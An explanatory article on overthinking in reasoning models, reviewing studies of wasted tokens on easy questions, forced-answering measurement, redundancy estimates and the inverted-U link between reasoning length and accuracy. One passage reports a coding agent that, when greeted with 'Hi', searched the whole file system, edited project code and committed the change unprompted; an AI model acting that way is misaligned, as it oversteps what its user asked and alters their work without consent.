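# Overthinking in reasoning models: wasted tokens on simple problems and the inverted-U curve of accuracy against reasoning length

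## What is a reasoning model, and what counts as overthinking?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that is longer than the question requires.

In *Efficient Reasoning Models*, a survey of ways to make such models cheaper to run, Feng, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 for the sum of 1 and 2. The reply was 619 tokens long, while by their count the ideal reply ("The answer is 3.") takes 17. The number 3 appears in the second paragraph of the reply. The model then counted fingers, moved along a number line, added up books, recalled basic addition facts, took the union of two sets and started on an equation in x, but never reached a different answer. This is only one example,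 but Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already measured the same pattern across whole test sets in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*.

### Tokens, traces and samples

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. It produces them one at a time, so every extra token takes computing time. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written, whether right or wrong.

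This dependence lets a model use its own text as scratch paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) recounts earlier findings that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the words "Let's think step by step", made models write out intermediate steps and do substantially better on complex tasks. These steps are called the chain of thought. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being prompted to, while an ordinary model tends to write a short one. The text a reasoning model produces before its final answer is its reasoning trace. Reasoning length is the size of that trace, which most studies measure in tokens and some in steps. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers commonly split a trace into steps at its line breaks.

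The same question can produce different traces, because at each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers use this variation by sampling many answers to one question and taking the most common, which papers call the mode. This procedure is called self-consistency. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, got 77.9% of the problems right on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, when each attempt was scored separately, and 86.7% with self-consistency. A wrong answer from one trace may therefore be just an unlucky draw, and extra computing time can go toward either one long trace or several shorter ones.

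### Two ways to learn long reasoning

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt whose final answer matched the known one or whose code passed the test cases, and it also rewarded attempts that followed the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

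The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each attempt against the others on the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its score, or "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The mean reward is then 0.25, and each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a needless fourth check in a correct attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

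R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its responses grew steadily longer. Self-correcting phrases also became more frequent, with a sudden rise in the word "wait". DeepSeek-AI interprets the longer responses as the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time. That is plausible, but accuracy and length rose together during training, so these trends alone don't show how much of the gain came from the added length.

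The other route is imitation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a stronger model's traces token by token. Training on example traces is called supervised fine-tuning, or distillation when another model wrote them. DeepSeek made a family of small models this way from about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these models did better than the small models it tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. Many experiments on overthinking use the distilled models because they take little compute to run and anyone can download them. Because they learned from whole traces, they may well have picked up the stronger model's redundant checks along with its methods.

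Most reasoning models are trained with both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe, and R1's training alternates between the two.

Longer reasoning was expected to help because o1 and R1, which reason at length, did well on hard problems. Chen and colleagues attribute that success to traces that try several strategies, break up complex steps and double-check the result. The idea that using more computation when a model answers improves accuracy is called test-time scaling.

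### Easy and hard questions

Whether the extra length helps depends heavily on the question. The same few test sets recur in this research, and the table lists them roughly from easy to hard, with DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on each. Chen and colleagues measured the figures in the first three rows, and those for AIME and GPQA come from DeepSeek-AI.

| Test set | What it contains | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
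| ASDIV | 2,305 elementary-school word problems, grades 1 to 6 | 97.1% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic; 1,319 in the test portion | 96.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems in seven subjects, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 | 96.4% |
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer | 79.8% (2024) |
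| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 71.5% (Diamond subset) |

Chen and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model from Meta that writes one short solution. It scored 95.6% on ASDIV, 1.5 points below R1, and 75.4% on MATH-500, 21 points below R1. The two models differ in more than trace length, so these gaps are at best a rough guide to what longer traces add, but they show how little room there is for improvement on the easy sets. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a single problem is worth more than three percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little unless the researchers have averaged over many samples.

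### One word for two claims

Chen and colleagues defined overthinking as excessive computation on simple problems with minimal benefit. DeepSeek-AI used the word in the same sense when it acknowledged, under the heading of token efficiency, that R1 still reasoned excessively on simpler questions. Later definitions also cover lost accuracy. Yue and colleagues include slow responses, higher computing costs and "even degraded answer accuracy", and Hu and colleagues apply the term both to redundant text and to the inverted-U curve, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls.

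*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two meanings of overthinking. Wasteful overthinking, which the paper calls "verbose", is reasoning past the point where the correct answer was available, without changing the result. Harmful overthinking is continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer and ending with a wrong one. Long reasoning about the sum of 1 and 2 is a clear case of waste. The paper's example of harm is a question about a food web that loses its gulls. The model first answered, correctly, that the krill would decrease, then kept reasoning and changed its answer to the herring, although its own explanation had the herring increasing.

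The claims that overthinking wastes tokens and that it lowers accuracy can be true or false independently of each other. A model that writes ten times as much as it needs to but never loses a correct answer increases its owner's bill without lowering its test scores. Another model might write short traces and still abandon correct answers in the last few lines. A study showing that most of a trace comes after the first correct answer is therefore evidence of waste, but it leaves open whether stopping earlier would have raised the score.

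Further reasoning also corrects mistakes. A trace may reach a wrong answer first and end on a right one, and a model that always stopped at its first answer would get those cases wrong. A count of harmful overthinking therefore does not show whether long reasoning lowers accuracy overall, which depends on whether it turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

### Forced answering

Both definitions depend on knowing when the correct answer became available, but a reasoning model normally gives its answer only at the end. Researchers, including Caldarella and colleagues, get around this with forced answering, which means cutting the trace off at some point and making the model answer from what it has written so far.

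1. The model answers the question in the usual way, and they keep the full trace.
2. They split the trace into steps at the line breaks.
3. They take every possible beginning of the trace: no steps at all, the first step, the first two, and so on up to the whole.
4. To each beginning they attach a fixed ending, "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of a final-answer box, and the model fills in the box.
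5. A separate small model extracts the answer, and they check it against the answer key.
6. They record the earliest cut that gives a correct answer.

Suppose a trace has 40 steps, and the earliest cut that gives a correct answer is after step 9. If the full trace also ends with a correct answer, the remaining 31 steps were wasteful. If it ends with a wrong answer, the case counts as harmful. If no cut gives a correct answer, the question counts as unsolved and neither label applies.

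A model's ordinary accuracy plus its rate of harmful overthinking therefore equals the share of questions it had right at some point. Qwen3, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered 55.8% of GPQA questions correctly. On another 22.1%, it had a correct answer at some cut but ended with a wrong one. It would therefore have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at the first correct cut. No real system can use this rule, because it requires the answer key.

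The figure also overstates how well the imaginary model would do. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, so the imaginary model had over a hundred chances to be right on a typical question, and with four options, a pure guess is right one time in four. Some of the "lost" correct answers must be lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking is more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses should be more frequent. This suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation, but it could still inflate the figure, since free-form questions may differ in other ways, such as being harder.

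When a trace is cut before step 1 and the forced answer is still right, the model could answer without writing any reasoning. Qwen3 did this on 37% of GPQA questions. But a correct forced answer is weaker evidence than a conclusion the model has written down. Chen and colleagues used the stricter test, counting an answer only where it appeared explicitly in the text. Forced answering will often place the first correct answer earlier, so more of the same trace counts as waste.

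The procedure seems fairly stable. Caldarella and colleagues repeated it for one model on one test set, using three random seeds, two wordings of the fixed ending and two models for extracting the answer. The ranking of questions by how much reasoning they needed stayed much the same, though changing the wording affected it most. The method works only where answers can be checked automatically, which is one reason so much of the evidence on overthinking comes from mathematics and science questions.

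They also used forced answering to test whether reducing wasted reasoning would reduce harmful overthinking. In models that reason about both pictures and text, they stopped each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. When that number was two, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The reported rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, and it reached 18.4% when the number was five.

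I would not lean on that increase.

By the definitions above, accuracy plus the rate of harmful overthinking equals the share of questions the model had right at some point, and cutting a trace short cannot increase that share. Yet the published figures add up to 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for those stopped at the five-step limit, so the rates cannot all describe the same traces in the same way. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. With the limit, traces were less than a third as long and slightly fewer answers were correct.

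## How much do reasoning models overspend on easy questions?

Chen and colleagues published the founding study of overthinking in December 2024. They asked a range of models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", and the reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than the conventional ones, about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, gave the answer after 39 tokens, but its full response ran to 901.

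The reply contained 13 solutions. Chen and colleagues define a solution as a part of the response that explicitly states an answer, and they used Llama-3.3-70B to mark where each one began and ended. QwQ first stated that 2 plus 3 equals 5. It then split the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, solved a small equation, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change anything. It used several of these methods more than once.

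### Two measures of efficiency

To turn such examples into a number, Chen and colleagues defined outcome efficiency, the average share of a response that the model had written by the time it first gave the correct answer:

$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\left(c_1\frac{f_1}{t_1} + c_2\frac{f_2}{t_2} + \dots + c_n\frac{f_n}{t_n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $t_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $f_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For QwQ's reply about 2 plus 3, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

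A response with no correct answer scores zero, so the measure reflects both accuracy and brevity. A conventional model that writes a single solution gets a score equal to its accuracy. The formula also counts every token after the first correct answer as waste, including any checking. Checking is hard to justify for 2 plus 3, but it can be sensible on a long calculation even when it changes nothing, because the model has no answer key. The formula can therefore overstate waste on long calculations.

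Solving a problem in several ways arguably also has some value in itself, so Chen and colleagues added process efficiency, the share of tokens spent on solutions that take a new approach, whether or not they are correct. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o group the 13 solutions by approach, which produced seven groups. The first solutions in each group totaled 323 of the 901 tokens, for a process efficiency of 35.8%. Across whole test sets, the second solution often repeated the method of the first as a check, the third was more likely to try something new, and solutions from the fourth onward repeated earlier ones more often than the third did.

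### What the extra tokens bought

The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.3-70B, using the averages that Chen and colleagues measured. The ratios and accuracy gains follow from their figures.

| Test set | Llama's tokens | R1's tokens | Ratio | R1's gain in accuracy | Solutions per R1 response | R1's outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 166 | 845 | 5.1 | 1.5 points | 4.5 | 45.9% |
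| GSM8K | 220 | 1,056 | 4.8 | 3.8 points | 4.3 | 48.9% |
| MATH-500 | 553 | 2,704 | 4.9 | 21.0 points | 4.3 | 51.0% |

R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on all three sets, but its gains in accuracy varied widely. It used roughly 45,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer on ASDIV, where its lead was small, and about 10,000 on MATH-500. Accuracy also depends on more than trace length. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a conventional model specialised in mathematics, beat QwQ on GSM8K, with 95.8% against 94.8%, while using less than half the tokens.

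The models used steadily more tokens as problems got harder, because each solution to a hard problem is longer, but they produced more repeated solutions on easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, while QwQ averaged 3.7 and 3.0. Even the models' shortest responses were several times longer than necessary.

Chen and colleagues also report that the first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases, but they counted only responses that contained a correct answer somewhere, so this isn't the accuracy of first solutions across all responses. In the remaining cases, up to 8%, the model found the correct answer only in a later solution, so later solutions were occasionally useful. The figure is evidence of wasteful overthinking, but it doesn't measure harmful overthinking, where a model abandons a correct answer, because a response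 that starts right and ends wrong still has a correct first solution.

### How much of a trace could be cut?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, updated the measurement using forced answering. They tested R1, the finished version of QwQ-32B, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Each model wrote three traces per problem, and the researchers kept the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended with the correct answer.

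They split each trace into steps at blank lines and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However". They then looked for the shortest beginning of the trace that gave a correct forced answer. If that beginning has $k^\star$ steps and the full trace has $N$, the redundancy of the trace is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

If the first 4 steps of a 20-step trace are enough to reach the answer, the trace has a redundancy of 80%. As a check, Zhai and colleagues gave the same opening steps to GPT-4o-mini, a small conventional model, and asked it for the answer.

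| Model | Test set | Redundancy, model answers for itself | Redundancy, GPT-4o-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 90.6% | 33.5% |
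| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Judging by the models' own forced answers, between 61% and 93% of steps were unnecessary. In six of the eight rows, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. In one trace, R1 finds the domain of the function log x², which is the answer, in the first step. It then takes another 85 steps, in which it derives the same result again, checks whether "log" means the natural logarithm, and tries a different reading of the notation. Redundancy was lower on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, it fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for the distilled model. In one base-conversion problem, R1 needed all 45 of its steps.

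Zhai and colleagues blame training rewards that ignore length, and they offer a proof for a simplified model of reasoning.

### Why the highest estimates are probably too high

A redundancy of 90% suggests that the model found the answer early and failed to stop. Some of these questions may not have needed any written reasoning, but Zhai and colleagues didn't test this, since their earliest cut came after the first step. Caldarella and colleagues tested models with no reasoning steps, and Qwen3 got more than a third of the GPQA questions right, some no doubt by guessing. The share could well be higher on grade-school arithmetic.

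If a model can answer from the question alone, its first step always appears sufficient, so redundancy depends only on the number of steps in the trace, $N$, and equals $1 - 1/N$. QwQ came close to this on GSM8K, needing 1.2 steps on average out of 23. The other steps were still unnecessary, but the underlying problem was that the model started a long trace at all.

R1's trace on a problem about seating people around a circular table supports the same conclusion. The first of its 141 steps only sets up the counting method, yet when the model was made to answer right after that step, its answer was correct. The answer prompt left no room for written working, so the model must have either calculated the result internally or remembered it.

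The models may have memorized some of the answers. GSM8K and MATH date from 2021, years before these models were released, so their questions and solutions could have been in the training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) points to indirect evidence of such a leak in another test. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better, which would make sense if the models had already seen some of the 2024 problems. This doesn't prove that GSM8K or MATH-500 leaked, but both are older and have had more time to do so.

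With GPT-4o-mini, 31% to 60% of steps were found to be redundant, which is another reason for caution. The difference was largest for Qwen3, at nearly 60 points. Zhai and colleagues think Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3 already had the answer and GPT-4o-mini did not, in which case the beginning of the trace contained less of the solution than the 90% figure implies. The GPT-4o-mini figures may themselves be too low, because it is the weaker model and had to answer without any working.

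The definition adds to the problem because it records the earliest success, even if a cut one step later would have produced a wrong answer. On a sample of correct MATH-500 traces, forced answers reached 75% to 85% accuracy only when the model had at least half of the trace to work from. A model also can't simply skip the steps that later turn out to be redundant. Zhai and colleagues also tried stopping R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. That removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often repeats intermediate results before it has finished.

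The data also have smaller problems. The researchers capped traces at 8,192 tokens, and R1 got only 77% of its MATH-500 traces right, compared with 96.4% in Chen and colleagues' measurements. The cap probably removed some long traces on hard problems, which would raise the average redundancy of the rest. Their check on the trace-splitting method also puts R1's redundancy on MATH-500 at about 76%, while the main results put it at 69%.

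Stricter definitions give lower figures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on their final answer. One of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, spent just over half its tokens this way, far below the 91% that Zhai and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiencies also imply that roughly half of R1's text came after the first correct answer. They retrained QwQ on its own shorter solutions, which shortened its MATH-500 responses by 48.6% with no loss of accuracy. About half is therefore a more defensible estimate than 90% for these mathematics sets.

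### Questions written to be easy

Newly written questions avoid some of the problems with old test sets. For *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Llama-4-Maverick, a conventional model from Meta, write simple questions and answers in 72 subjects. The same model then answered each question eight times, and they kept only the questions for which all eight answers matched the original. This left 1,327 questions, to which they added 133 of the easiest problems from MATH. One question is how long a 1-metre steel rod is in centimetres.

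To score a model, they calculate the share of questions it answers correctly using fewer than $t$ reasoning tokens, and average that share over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1,000. For a single question, this amounts to

$$\text{score}_i = \text{correct}_i \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T_i}{1000}\right)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens. A correct answer after 200 tokens earns 0.8, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. The limit of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a higher one would be kinder to most models.

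Every reasoning model used more than 100 tokens per question on average, and most used over 1,300. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used the fewest, at 154, and scored 83.3. OpenAI's o3 used 235 tokens and scored 78.6, while Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, used 3,303 and scored 6.4. Most conventional models scored around 95.

The other half of the benchmark consists of hard puzzles and competition problems, which conventional models do badly on. GPT-4.1 answered 97.1% of the easy questions correctly but only 21.7% of the hard ones. Aggarwal and colleagues combine the scores from the two halves with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. Of the 33 models they tested, o3 scored highest at 71.1. The best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 68.3, and no other open model reached 60.

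Some models in the test can answer with or without reasoning, and comparing their two modes is fairer than comparing R1 with Llama. The table shows their results on the easy questions.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
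| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |

All four models did slightly better with reasoning on these questions, although Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that it does not improve performance. Sonnet 4 used about 37,000 reasoning tokens for each additional correct answer, and Qwen3-235B used about 117,000. The gains could also be partly an artefact, since one model wrote the general questions, filtered them and graded the answers. A separate analysis of the Qwen3 models, by type of answer, found only limited evidence that reasoning lowered accuracy. The main harm from overthinking on easy questions therefore appears to be wasted time and money.

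Trace length also depended on features that had little to do with difficulty. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Questions with numeric answers led to longer traces than other questions, even when they asked for a simple fact. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the heavy use of mathematics in training has taught models to treat any number as a sign that a calculation is needed.

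Reasoning models also use too many tokens on simple factual questions. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, from August 2025, includes five questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia. Every model answered all five correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average to do so.

### Where reasoning starts to pay

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on elementary word problems, date arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual recall. They ran the Qwen3 models (0.6 to 235 billion parameters) with and without reasoning. Reasoning took five to twenty times as long on simple questions. On the simple reasoning tasks, it helped mainly the models below about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the difference mostly shrank towards zero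 in larger ones. On factual recall, it made almost no difference at any size.

Their more detailed results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model, don't fit that summary very well. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on first-grade word problems, but from 76.0% to 90.4% on fifth-grade problems and from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K. Part of these larger gains may come from a weak starting point. Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller conventional model, scored 92.6% on GSM8K in Chen and colleagues' test with a short written solution. Qwen3-235B may have been answering too briefly without reasoning, in which case a short chain of thought might have recovered much of the gain.

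The date questions come in five levels of difficulty. On the first two, Qwen3-235B was already about 95% correct without reasoning and gained two to four points with it. At the third level, accuracy rose from 32% to 53%, and at the fifth from 9% to 45%, with traces of about 3,000 words. The harder levels involve counting across hundreds or thousands of days and tracking leap years. The question in the paper's title, about the date 1,000 days later, seems to belong with these, so it may be a poor example of a question that needs no thought. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy levels off near 50% however much the model writes, but the gain at the fifth level is hard to describe as waste.

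Shojaee and colleagues at Apple controlled difficulty more precisely by using puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The researchers used this and three other puzzles to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

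On the easiest puzzles, the conventional versions did as well as or better than the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles. A simulator check of the solutions inside the traces showed that, on easy puzzles, the reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore incorrect ones. These results are the strongest hint in these studies that reasoning can lower accuracy on easy problems, but they are only a hint, because each model had 25 samples at each puzzle size and one failed attempt changes the accuracy by four points.

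### Commercial models in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are openly available, and many are now old. There is less evidence on newer commercial models, and it rarely concerns questions as simple as 2 plus 3. The closest is *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026), which uses 14 kinds of basic mathematics task and generates new examples for every test, so a model can't have memorised the answers. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained no accuracy when the researchers raised the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, from low to medium to high.

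The highest effort settings also add little on harder questions. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared accuracy with token use on seven benchmarks. Raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond, less than one of its 198 questions. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as competition mathematics, and much less on tests of knowledge, because further thought can't supply a missing fact.

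Some current models can still produce very long reasoning. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, set to high effort, spent 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single turn of a guessing game based on Wikipedia articles. It often hit its 64,000-token limit before completing an answer. At medium effort, it beat two rival models running at high effort. The game isn't trivial, and that comparison is between different models, but the high-effort setting is clearly too high if it often leaves no room for the answer.

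A model working as an agent, with access to files and commands, can also overspend by taking unnecessary actions. Quesma's *the true cost of saying hi to an ai agent*, a company blog post from July 2026, tested 14 models by typing "Hi" to each in a small software project. GPT-5.5 replied after two tool calls. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 24, and in one run it searched the whole file system for a task, edited the code and saved the change to the project's history. The test had five runs per model and didn't count reasoning tokens, so it is more of an illustration than a measurement. A greeting in a code project is also more ambiguous than an arithmetic question.

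The differences between models are large. *ReEfBench* (2026), a test of hard logic problems, found that Claude Opus 4.5 used about 3,500 tokens per problem, while Qwen3-235B used 16,600 to reach a similar depth of reasoning. Their traces scored 0.28 and 0.77, respectively, on the benchmark's own redundancy scale.

Some commercial models appear to adjust how much they reason to the task. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on small computing problems of increasing size. On hard problems, such as deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, accuracy without reasoning soon fell to chance, and GPT-5.2's reasoning grew in proportion to problem size. On easy ones, such as finding the largest item, the models were nearly perfect without reasoning, and when they did reason, their token use stayed level as the problems grew.

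## Are longer answers less often right?

Wrong answers usually come with longer reasoning than right ones. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from two small reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters each, DeepScaleR and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the MATH test set, the distilled model's correct responses averaged 2,907 tokens and its wrong ones 6,521. DeepScaleR's averages were 2,460 and 6,106. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found the same pattern for R1 itself on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

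The researchers in these studies did not control how much the models wrote, and compared the results afterwards. Such comparisons can show that length and error are correlated, but several things could produce that correlation even if length does no harm.

### Hard questions draw long traces

The most obvious explanation is difficulty. Hard questions take more work and also produce more mistakes, so across a test set, long traces will tend to be wrong more often than short ones even if the extra reasoning is useful. Suppose a model answers one easy and one hard question 100 times each, and longer traces help a little on both.

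| Question | Short traces | Right | Long traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Both together | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 51 (51%) |

The long traces are right more often than the short ones on each question, but far less often when the two questions are pooled, because most of the long traces come from the hard question and most of the short ones from the easy question. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

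Su and colleagues have evidence that real models behave this way. They took the MATH questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly in all ten attempts. It averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions the other model also got right every time, and 2,833 on those the other model sometimes got wrong, which suggests they were harder. Since DeepScaleR made no mistakes in either group, the extra length here reflects difficulty rather than errors.

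The same problem affects the clearest-looking curve from 2026. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 MATH-500 traces by length into ten equal groups and calculated each group's accuracy.

| Length group | R1, average words | R1, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, average words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
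| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

R1's accuracy follows an inverted-U curve. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen3's curve essentially flat, but it drops 31 percentage points between the second and ninth groups before recovering in the last. Each group has only 45 traces, so R1's initial rise from 36 right answers to 42 could be chance. Its fall to 20 at the end is too large to be chance.

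Each model's traces cover 150 different problems, so the short groups probably contain mostly easy problems and the long groups mostly hard ones. Zhai and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing traces within each of MATH's five difficulty levels. R1's accuracy was 79.8% across all its traces and 87.6% across those no longer than the median for their level. Some of the effect therefore remains after the correction, but problems within a level still vary a lot in difficulty.

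Accuracy curves pooled across problems can also slope in opposite directions for the same model on different tests. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on several thousand problems with a limit of about 32,000 reasoning tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 97% for traces under 2,000 tokens to 72% for those that finished between 16,000 and 32,000. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it rose from 55% for traces of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens to 65% for the longest ones that finished. A rule that long reasoning lowers accuracy would not predict the SuperGPQA result, although a different mix of easy and hard questions could produce either trend.

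### Many traces of one question

Sampling the same question many times removes this problem, because every trace then faces the same difficulty. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 R1 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and sorted each problem's traces into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. To combine the problems, they put each one's lengths on a common scale:

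$$x = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of a trace, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest traces for that problem, so the shortest trace gets 0 and the longest gets 1. Averaged over the 30 problems, accuracy again rose and then fell, although some problems showed the pattern more clearly than others. The peak came at different lengths for different problems, so the result doesn't give a single token count at which R1 should stop.

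The scale is sensitive to outliers. If 49 of a problem's 50 traces are between 5,000 and 12,000 tokens long and the other is 30,000, that trace is the only one in the top bin, so the problem's accuracy there is either 0% or 100%. Averaging over problems helps, but the right-hand end of the curve may still depend on a few unusually long traces.

Marjanović and colleagues also had R1 multiply pairs of numbers, with 40 pairs at each size and six traces per pair. R1 was always right for numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong above twelve, whatever the length of the trace. Accuracy rose and fell with length only for numbers of seven to eleven digits. Length can visibly affect accuracy only when a question is neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

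They later repeated the AIME analysis with Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found the same curve shape for both. GPT-OSS writes much shorter traces than R1, without the repeated checks and fresh starts, so the falling part of the curve doesn't seem to require that repetition.

Su and colleagues used ranks instead of bins. They ordered the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest, then calculated the accuracy of all the shortest responses, all the second-shortest, and so on. Each rank contains one response to every question, so question difficulty is the same across ranks.

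| Model | Test set | Rank with the highest accuracy, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH | Second-shortest |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | GSM8K | Fourth-shortest |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH | Shortest |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K | Second-shortest |

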